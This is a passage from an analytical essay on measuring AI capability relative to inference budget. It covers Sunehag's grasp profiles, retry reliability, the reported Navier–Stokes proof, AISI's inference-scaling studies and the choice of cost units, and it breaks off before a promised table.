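The limit on hints is necessary because information can replace work. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program searches for the single string of n bits that a test accepts, and it tries only strings that begin with the bits in the hint. Suppose the string is 20 ones and the search reaches it last. Without a hint, the program needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 tests. With the first ten bits, it needs 1,024, and with all twenty it needs one. A program limited to 10,000 tests needs a seven-bit hint, which leaves 2^13 = 8,192 strings to try. If one system receives better hints than another, comparing their results therefore partly measures the difference in hints.

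Sunehag calls the set of levels a system can reach within a work budget its *grasp* at that budget:

G(λ, w) = {q : the least work for q, with hints of length at most λ, is no more than w}

As w grows, the set can gain levels but not lose them. The sets for all values of w make up the system's *grasp profile*, which is the performance-cost curve again. It shows which levels are within reach on a given budget and how much work a given level takes.

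One system *dominates* another if, at every budget compared, its set of levels contains the other's. Sunehag proves that this amounts to needing no more work for any level that the other system can reach, provided that the budgets compared include the other's least-work values. (His weak version of dominance also covers two systems with identical profiles.)

When two systems' curves cross, neither system dominates the other. For example, suppose the five-second and seven-second procedures are two systems, and the levels are qualities of at least 0.5 and at least 0.7. The first system reaches 0.5 in five seconds and never reaches 0.7. The second needs seven seconds to reach either level. With a budget of six seconds, the first system is ahead because only it reaches any level. With eight seconds, the second is ahead because it reaches both levels and the first reaches one.

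Ranking the two systems anyway would require deciding whether being ahead at six seconds matters more than being ahead at eight, and the two curves don't determine that. A narrower range of budgets can restore a ranking. The five-second procedure dominates if all the budgets lie between five and six seconds, and the seven-second procedure dominates if they all lie above seven.

Sunehag also has a version of the narrower form, in which a system *knows* how to reach a level, relative to a budget, if its least work for that level fits within the budget. For a list of targets, each with its own budget and hint limit, a system's capability is the set of targets it can reach. A system that dominates another at every budget, on every task and with every hint limit also does at least as well on any such list. Doing at least as well on one list does not establish dominance, because the list may leave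 out other conditions, such as an eight-second budget when it tests only at six.

These definitions distinguish two kinds of improvement. Giving the same model more computation moves it along its curve, whereas training can change the curve. Sunehag's example is a neural network trained on the values that a chess program's search assigns to moves. After training, the network can play strongly without searching, so it needs little computation to reach a level that used to require a lot.

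However, grasp does not distinguish between remembering answers and having a method for finding them. A chess program with a table of all endgames with few pieces has an excellent grasp of those endgames, because looking up a result takes hardly any work. Block's lookup table would likewise have an excellent grasp of an hour's conversation. Sunehag measures the work of building such a table separately, as *acquisition depth*. A limit on the work of answering therefore excludes exhaustive search but allows the table. Excluding both also requires a limit on the size of the state.

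### Twenty-two attempts against five

With the same prompt and budget, a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Sunehag therefore defines the *reliable work budget* as the smallest budget at which the chance of returning an acceptable answer reaches a chosen threshold. He counts a failed run as taking infinite work, so the average work would be infinite whenever a run could fail.

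He compares two states of a model, for example before and after further training. Each attempt costs the same amount c, and an attempt succeeds with probability 1/10 in the first state and 2/5 in the second. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, all of the first k attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^k. To succeed with probability α, the model needs

k = log(1 − α) / log(1 − θ), rounded up to a whole number.

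For 90 percent reliability, this gives log 0.1 / log 0.9 = 21.9 for the first state and log 0.1 / log 0.6 = 4.5 for the second. The model needs 22 attempts in the first state and 5 in the second, at a cost of 22c and 5c. The same formula gives the numbers for other thresholds:

| Required reliability | Attempts at 1/10 | Attempts at 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 5 |
| 99% | 44 | 10 |

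With unlimited attempts, the model eventually succeeds with probability 1 in either state, so the two states are equally capable if we measure capability by the plateau. But with a budget of 5c, the model has a 92 percent chance of success in one state and 41 percent in the other, so its capability relative to that budget differs greatly between them.

Sunehag adds that the least work is the same in both states if the input may dictate which tokens the model chooses, because each state can then produce the right answer at cost c. Training has changed only how likely the model is to give that answer.

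The calculation assumes that the system can recognise a correct attempt. Sunehag scores only the answer the system finally returns, so a correct draft that it discards doesn't count, and checking uses up part of the budget. The calculation also assumes that the success rate is the same for every task. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine would also succeed in 10 percent of single attempts, but retrying would not raise its score.

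A higher success rate per attempt does not always mean a lower cost, either. If an attempt in the first state cost a fifth as much, the 22 attempts would cost 4.4c, and the less reliable state would reach 90 percent at a lower cost.

### Grasp, grind and the Navier–Stokes proof

Sunehag uses the word *grind* for success that comes from a great deal of work despite low grasp. On Rule 102, the simulator grinds by performing half a million cell updates, while the shortcut scans the row once. His most prominent case, which is much larger, comes from OpenAI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that an internal OpenAI system had solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The proof is meant to show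 that a smooth three-dimensional flow, driven by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time, where its speed grows without limit.

By OpenAI's figures, about 10,000 agents (copies of a model working on their own and sending one another messages) worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company put the cost of the computation at millions of dollars. The proof is 166 pages long. At 1,000 tokens per page, the agents produced roughly 780,000 tokens for every token of proof.

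These figures suggest grind but don't prove it on Sunehag's definitions, because a successful run gives only an upper limit on the least work needed. The run shows that the system can reach the result with 130 billion tokens, but not whether it could have done so with 13 billion. To prove that the system needs that many, one would have to show that every run with fewer tokens fails. The announcement gives one point on a performance-cost curve, and nobody has published the rest.

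Even that point depends on which tokens are counted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* gives a total of about 300 billion tokens for all the problems that OpenAI's agents attempted in this effort. Someone who wants to know how many tokens it takes to solve some famous problem, not this one in particular, would use the larger figure.

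The proof's correctness was still partly unsettled when the latest reports appeared. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians thought the proof was technically correct. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* still counted only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved.

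A correct proof could still leave mathematicians with little understanding of the problem. Sunehag reports that a few days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving such problems is mainly a proxy for developing mathematical insight. He thought a solution from an autonomous system with enormous computing resources would add almost nothing to mathematics if the solution's workings stayed hidden from the public.

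Sunehag turns this into a question about readers' grasp. A proof improves human grasp if it gives mathematicians ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. The amount of computation used to find the proof does not determine whether it does this, since a large search can find a simple and useful idea, and an unreadable argument can take little computation to find.

The evidence so far is mixed. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Sunehag mentions two other studies. One, posted the day after the announcement, uses a language model to inspect the Lean code and prove a further result from OpenAI's theorem. The other explains part of the construction more accessibly. The first shows that people can build on the theorem, but they could do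 that without understanding its proof. The second is closer to what Tao asked for.

OpenAI's later work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, shows an even wider gap between correctness and understanding. In November 2026 a committee of five physicists said they were satisfied with the company's proof of the first part of another Clay problem, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. In Sunehag's terms, the machine has reached the level, but human understanding has so far gained little.

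### Dependence on the machine and the counting rule

Critics can object that a capability relative to a budget is not a property of the AI system, because it changes with the hardware and with what one counts as a unit of work. For example, the count for the Rule 102 shortcut depends on whether the machine can jump straight to a cell. Russell and Subramanian call their own standard machine-dependent. Sunehag requires the evaluator to fix the boundary of the system, the form of its inputs, the scoring and the counting rule before making any comparison.

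Many changes of machine or unit do not affect how two systems compare. If a new chip halves the running time of both, both curves shift by the same factor, so whichever system dominated before still dominates, and curves that crossed still cross. The same holds for any conversion of costs that preserves their order and is the same for both systems. A ranking can change only if the conversion differs between the systems, for example if one system's tokens cost five times as much as the other's. In such cases, the choice of unit has to be justified.

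Russell and Subramanian propose a more ambitious answer, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times as fast as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The definition ignores constant factors, as complexity theorists do when they describe how running time grows.

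They use it to build a program that works when the deadline is unknown. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then for four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the real deadline t falls between 4 and 8 seconds. Running every program up to the eight-second one takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, which is less than four times t. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them all before the deadline, with an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for exactly that deadline. The same calculation works for every later doubling.

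This removes much of the dependence on the machine, but it can also hide the difference in inference cost that made people doubt whether two systems were equally capable. A thousandfold difference is also a constant factor, so with k = 1,000 the slower system may count as optimal along with the faster one. Russell and Subramanian themselves would be satisfied with such a program only if k is not enormous.

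It seems better to accept that capability depends on the budget and to state that dependence. How well a chess program plays on a given computer under tournament rules is a definite fact that other people can check. It is a fact about the program, the computer and the clock together, and anyone making a claim about the program alone would have to specify the computers on which it holds.

### Pairs of systems without a ranking

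The broader form of the view leaves many pairs of systems unranked. One system dominates another across a set of tasks only if it is at least as good on every task at every budget. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two systems has the better curve on each of ten tasks. The chance that the same system wins all ten is 1 in 512, and allowing for curves that cross would lower it further. Averaging scores over tasks gives each system a single curve, which makes a ranking more likely but hides which tasks each system is good at.

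Russell and Subramanian's treatment of unknown deadlines offers a way to rank profiles whose curves cross. Given a probability for each deadline, every profile has an expected value, and the profiles can be ranked by these values. If all deadlines up to some last moment are equally likely, the expected value is proportional to the area under the profile up to that moment.

Which procedure is better depends on the latest possible deadline. If deadlines are spread evenly over ten seconds, the five-second procedure is worth 0.25 and the seven-second procedure 0.21. Over twenty seconds, the values are 0.375 and 0.455, which reverses the order. Over twelve seconds, the two are worth the same. An evaluator who reports only that one procedure is better has made an unstated judgement about deadlines.

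Ranking two systems can require this kind of judgement even when cost is left out. If they have equal scores but miss different questions, somebody has to decide which questions matter more. Legg and Hutter get a single number for every agent only because they give each environment a weight. A distribution over budgets weights budgets in the same way, and a user who knows the actual deadline or price can replace it with a single budget.

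## How measured capability changes with the inference budget

The two views would agree in practice if every system's performance levelled off at a small inference budget and the systems ranked the same at every budget. An evaluator could then run each system to its plateau, report that score and ignore inference cost. Early language models came close to this. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that GPT-3, a 2020 model, could do little more with ten million dollars of computation than with ten dollars.

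The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, thinks models became better at using large inference budgets around November 2025. AISI's March 2026 post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, describes tests that it and the security company Irregular ran on models released before and during November 2025. Many older models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow.

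In a June 2026 study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on more kinds of task. They gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and added earlier AISI results on two sets of cyber tasks.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

The six models came out between May 2025 and March 2026. Three are successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three are from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). In TerminalBench, a model must complete tasks on a computer by typing commands, and in SWE-Bench Pro it must change real software so that a set of tests passes. FrontierMath consists of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and the study used its hard subset. Another language model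 grades the replies against criteria written by physicians.

Each model ran ten times on every task, five with feedback and five without. With feedback, the test software reported whether each answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run after the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Either way, the model could submit up to 999 answers. When the text of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model so the run could continue. The software also stopped a run early if a separate model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

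For the performance-cost curves, a run scores zero until it produces its best answer, and keeps that answer's score from then on. The table gives the average gain across both conditions combined, from the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow to the study's cap. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, which is only a rough conversion.

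| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
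| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures. Since the gains are averages over six models, the figures probably show how much the models differ. If so, some models gained about 20 points on the top two benchmarks and others almost nothing. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points. These problems are public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

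TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because its budget grew by only 37 percent, while the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gains nearly as much as FrontierMath. Its "usual budget" is also a generous estimate. The benchmark limits time instead of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues converted its longest limit, 3.3 hours, into tokens, although half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less. HealthBench is flat in this test, gaining only a third of a point from 625 times the budget.

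The study and its companion post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, appear to contradict each other because they start from different budgets. The post reports a gain of about 25 percent on software engineering, without specifying whether this means points or a proportion of the earlier score. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks. The post measures the gain from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Published evaluations use budgets of about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and about 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The post starts near the bottom of these ranges and the paper at the top, and most of the improvement happens in between. Whether software tests "miss" much capability therefore depends on which evaluator's budget is treated as usual.

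### Feedback that users may not have

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Models gained 15.5 points beyond the usual budget with feedback and 8.3 without it. Scores rose by 25.2 points between a run's first answer and its best one with feedback, and by 9.3 without it. A model that learns its answer is wrong can try the next most likely one. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but a question whose answer is a small whole number is nearly as easy to guess in a dozen attempts. Scores kept rising for 12 or 13 submissions.

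SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback clearly raised the success rate, though by less. A programmer can often get such feedback by running tests, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. Someone who asks a medical question usually has no quick way to check the reply, so the results without feedback are more relevant to them.

Even those results are too favourable, because a run counts as a success if any answer in it was right, whereas a real user has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, and they fell most on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best answer from each run recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

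Under this scoring rule, the curves also can never fall, as in Russell and Subramanian's model. Every point on a curve comes from a run under the full cap, so the value at 64,000 tokens shows how far a long run had got by then. A model that had to finish within 64,000 tokens might work differently and score higher, just as a different prompt might have helped Qwen3-8B in Verma's eight-token test. The study may therefore understate scores at small budgets and overstate the gain from larger ones.

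### Whether the curves reach a plateau

A defender of the function view would judge a model by its answers on the plateau, so evaluators need to be able to find the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it rises by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, which is equivalent to a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase.

By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models that AISI had tested on 71 "capture the flag" tasks were still improving at 50 million. In these tasks, a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, at a high one. On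 HealthBench, every curve was flat before 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of six models had levelled off by 5 million tokens when they had no feedback.

Under this rule, a curve can easily count as "still improving". Each FrontierMath curve is an average over 60 runs, so one late success adds 1.7 points, which is enough. On the benchmarks with 100 tasks, two late successes in 500 runs are enough. A curve that counts as rising could therefore be very close to its plateau.

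A flat curve can also come from the test's rules. Without feedback, 98 percent of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94 percent of those on FrontierMath ended because the model kept repeating its answer. Very few ran out of tokens, so a higher cap could hardly have helped. All runs used one simple *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. Other software might have got these models to try a new approach. The plateau in such a test depends on both the model and the evaluation protocol, so it is a poor guide to what the model could do without any limit.

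In a further comparison that supports this, McFadyen and colleagues used their data to estimate what happens when ten independent runs split the budget of one long run. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
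| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Treated as two systems, one long run and ten short runs have curves that cross on all five benchmarks, so neither is better at every budget. Which is better also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the cap.

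Grading noise could account for part of HealthBench's large gain from ten runs. For this comparison, a reply passes if it scores at least 0.38 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. When McFadyen and colleagues compared the grading model with two stronger ones, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. Taking the best of ten results favours upward errors. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go up as often as down, but that is true of an average, not of the best of ten. With errors of that size, a reply that deserves 0.30 would pass about 37 percent of the time, and ten such replies would include at least one pass 99 percent of the time if the errors were independent. McFadyen and colleagues found that errors tend to cluster on the same tasks, which weakens this effect.

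### New tasks, or the same tasks for less

Newer models might score higher at a fixed budget only because they need fewer tokens. If a new model did everything its predecessor did with a tenth of the tokens, the older model would match it when given ten times the budget. On the function view, the two would then be equally capable, and the apparent progress would only be a drop in inference cost.

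McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting the improvement from one model generation to the next into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. *Reliability* is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve them. The table shows the change from the oldest to the newest model for a task of average difficulty, calculated from their estimates.

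| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture the flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Newer models used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks, and only a quarter as many on the capture-the-flag tasks. But they could solve more tasks on all six, including two where tokens per solution did not clearly change. The harder tasks that newer models solve may take more tokens, which would hide some of the reduction. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the tasks that every model could solve. The results were similar, with a 60 percent reduction on capture the flag and still no clear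 change on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath had only four such problems, too few to analyse.

Humanity's Last Exam is probably the best evidence against the idea that newer models only do the same things with fewer tokens. On its 100 questions, the older models without feedback levelled off well before the token cap, so more tokens without feedback would not have let them catch up. The evidence is weaker on TerminalBench and capture the flag, where the older models were still improving when the test stopped. "Reach" in this study means what a model can solve within the cap, so an older model with ten times the tokens might solve some of the tasks that only newer models solved here.

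According to AISI, which has not yet published the details, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite. If so, a newer model can have a higher average curve without beating its predecessor on every task.

Averaged over whole benchmarks, though, the study found little evidence that a larger budget puts an older model ahead of a newer one. Newer models tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets and to reach higher final scores, so a larger budget mostly widened their lead. This is only a tendency, since most benchmarks had just six models. Still, of the two conditions under which the views would agree in practice, the evidence against early plateaus is much clearer than the evidence against stable rankings.

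### How long a task can be

AISI also reports its cyber results as *time horizons*. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI used to calculate this at 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increases the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and one other recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

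Measured progress is also faster with a larger inference budget. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend is about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

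A token limit has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI plotted the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 78 cyber tasks and for 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The number of tokens grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long would take an AI system between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are the most likely to be able to finish them. About 8 percent of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget passed 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

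The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the rise in horizons. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an earlier AISI post, reports that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight or more. Without a token limit, the best models succeeded so often that their horizons became "impossible to calculate". Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the suite.

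The 2-hour figure is also puzzling. According to the same post, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, which would suggest a horizon well above 2 hours. Failures on shorter tasks could have pulled the estimate down, or AISI may have taken the figure from its trend line instead of the best model's results.

McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier cyber runs, so these publications do not independently confirm one another. Irregular ran separate tests, with different tasks and a limit of 1,000 turns, and also found that newer models gained more from large budgets. AISI adds that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

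### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

The choice of budget also affected how people judged GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the model scored 58.6 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, against 57.7 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. It scored 81.8 against 79.0 on CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, and 82.7 against 75.1 on TerminalBench. Brown recalls that many people took these small gains to mean that the new model was hardly better.

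He thinks the table hid the real difference. At their maximum settings, GPT-5.4 uses much more thinking time than GPT-5.5, so the two similar scores came from different amounts of computation. He says GPT-5.5 is a substantial improvement when the models are compared at equal thinking time. Suppose each doubling of tokens adds 5 points on some test, and the two models score the same at their maximum settings, where GPT-5.4 uses four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. With only as many tokens as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 would score 10 points lower.

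The models score nearly the same at the maximum setting, but not at a fixed number of tokens. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a conference talk, Brown says that current models, with suitable software around them, can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks. Resolving the difference by letting GPT-5.5 think until it stops improving would therefore take too long. Brown argues for plotting performance against computation instead.

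Brown works for the company that sells both models, and his claim needs the two curves as evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on three coding tests, including SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench. But SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* notes that GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token, so it would be cheaper for the same score only if it used less than half as many tokens.

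### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Charts of performance against inference cost usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the cost by the same factor, such as ten. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight rising line on such a chart means total cost grows exponentially with the score, even though it looks like steady progress. Each further point multiplies the total cost by the same factor.

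On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take 25 times the budget, or 1.25 billion tokens, and the 25 after that would take about 31 billion. AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If cost grew in proportion, runs at the two larger budgets would cost about $250 and $6,250.

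Ord calls an exponential rise in cost the typical sign of brute force. When other researchers ran models thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best answer, the results were also close to a straight line between about 20 and 80 percent. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model whose launch made these charts popular, did better than brute force, but he argues that the chart alone can't show this.

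He also gives an example of a comparison with no common budget. When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, a chart showed it far above o1 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. But the cheapest version of o3 used more than 10 times as much computation as the cheapest o1, and the most expensive version used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained the o3 in the chart on this kind of puzzle, but had not done so with o1. So the chart could not show how much better o3 would be for the same money.

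Ord considers a leftward shift of the curve a modest improvement, because costs fall by a constant factor but still grow exponentially. He would find a higher plateau or a steeper slope more impressive. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that can't affect its decision. At best it halves the exponent, so a search of 10^12 positions shrinks to about 10^6.

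McFadyen and colleagues later measured slopes over shared budgets, as Ord had asked. Newer models had clearly steeper curves on capture the flag, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly steeper ones on the other three benchmarks with measured slopes. By Ord's standard, recent models have therefore made substantial progress on some kinds of task and much less on others.

A benchmark score can rise logarithmically with the inference budget even when a system uses the same number of tokens for each minute of human work. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and an AI system needs 10,000 tokens for each of those minutes. It solves one task with a budget of 10,000 tokens per task, two with 20,000, and all ten with 5.12 million. Each doubling of the budget adds 10 percentage points, so the score forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic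 budget axis. The required budget grows exponentially with the score because each task takes a person twice as long as the one before.

AISI's comparison of tokens with human time suggests that its cyber tasks may work partly like this, since the tokens needed grew no faster than the time a person would take. But the comparison includes only tasks that some model solved within its budget. If many of the unsolved tasks are long, the tokens needed could grow faster with task length than AISI's figures indicate.

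## Which costs to count, and where the system ends

GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on some coding tests, but each token cost twice as much, so the newer model could be ahead on a token budget and behind on a dollar budget. The result of comparing systems within a budget can therefore depend on which unit of cost the evaluator chooses. It can also depend on where the evaluator draws the *system boundary*, the line between the work that counts as the system's own and whatever it receives from outside.

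*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argues that reports of progress leave out most of what a system uses. It lists eight resources: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human help (which it calls manipulation), computation, network facilities and time. It then checks which of these resources were reported for five Go-playing systems in DeepMind's AlphaGo series and 20 systems that learned to play Atari games. Nearly all the papers on these systems reported performance in full, but none accounted for hardware, and only three of the 20 Atari entries fully accounted for computation.

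Including the costs can change which systems count as progress. AlphaGo Zero played better than the first AlphaGo, used less computation and learned from no human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, was not on the Pareto frontier for Go, meaning that another system did better on at least one of these three measures and no worse on the others. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still consider AlphaZero a breakthrough because it also plays chess and shogi.

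### Five units of cost

| Unit | What it measures | Comparisons it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that a model reads and writes | One model at several budgets |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculations that a program performs | Algorithms and model designs, whatever the chips and prices |
| Money | What a buyer pays | A buyer's choice between services on a given date |
| Elapsed time | How long a user waits | Tasks with a deadline |
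| Energy | Electricity that the hardware uses | Hardware and environmental effects |

Tokens are easy to count, but models divide text into them differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between 4 and 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) compares several tokenizers on identical texts. For English, the highest count was 1.22 times the lowest, but for Tamil and Khmer it was more than five times the lowest.

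*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) recommends comparing models' prediction scores using a unit that belongs to the text, such as the character. Measuring cost this way would require choosing between units such as bytes and characters, which can give opposite results. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Bangla takes fewer tokens than English per byte of text (1.11 against 1.45) but about twice as many per character (2.93 against 1.45), because a Bangla character takes up more bytes. Characters are also a poorer guide than tokens to how much computation a language model does, because the model runs once for every token it writes, however long the token is.

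Tokens also differ in cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) did 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on programming tasks. Output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens and 51.1 percent of the bill, so an average output token cost about 38 times as much as an average input token. Most of the input was text that the server had already processed and stored, which cost less.

Counting only the tokens a model spends on reasoning is worse still. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compared the reasoning settings of eight models. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at the low setting. With reasoning off, it needed 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4, and on each call it had to reread the growing record of the task.

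Arithmetic operations account for some of these differences. Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, count the operations in a run as

C = cN + βQ

where N is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats, and Q is the number of query-key comparisons it makes between tokens. The model's design fixes the two prices, c and β. For Qwen3.6-27B, c/β is about 124,000, so a token with 124,000 tokens before it takes twice as many operations as one at the beginning of a text.

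The number of operations still depends on how the provider runs the model. An agent sends its whole record back with each call, and the server may keep or drop the model's earlier reasoning. Wisznia and colleagues took recorded runs of Qwen3-8B and calculated how much computation the same output would take under different rules. When the server could reuse stored results, dropping the reasoning took 1.74 times as much computation as keeping it, because the server has to recompute everything after a removed passage. When the server could reuse nothing, dropping the reasoning took only 0.34 times as much, because there was less text to process.

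The number of operations is also a poor guide to time. Speculative decoding, for example, uses more operations but takes less time. Much of the difference comes from *batching*, in which hardware reads a model's weights once and uses them for many requests. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that an output token's relative cost falls by a factor of 22.5 when 70 requests share the hardware instead of one. Parallel work makes elapsed time an even worse guide to the amount of work done. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours, but one agent doing the same amount of work would have needed up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

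Energy use can be compared across chips and, unlike price, includes no profit margin. But energy per request also falls with batching, and the figure depends on whether the meter covers only the chip, the whole server, or the building with its cooling.

### Fewer tokens, a larger bill

Money adds up input, output and reasoning in a single figure, but this figure depends on prices. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, programming and factual questions. For two of the models, the bills break down as follows:

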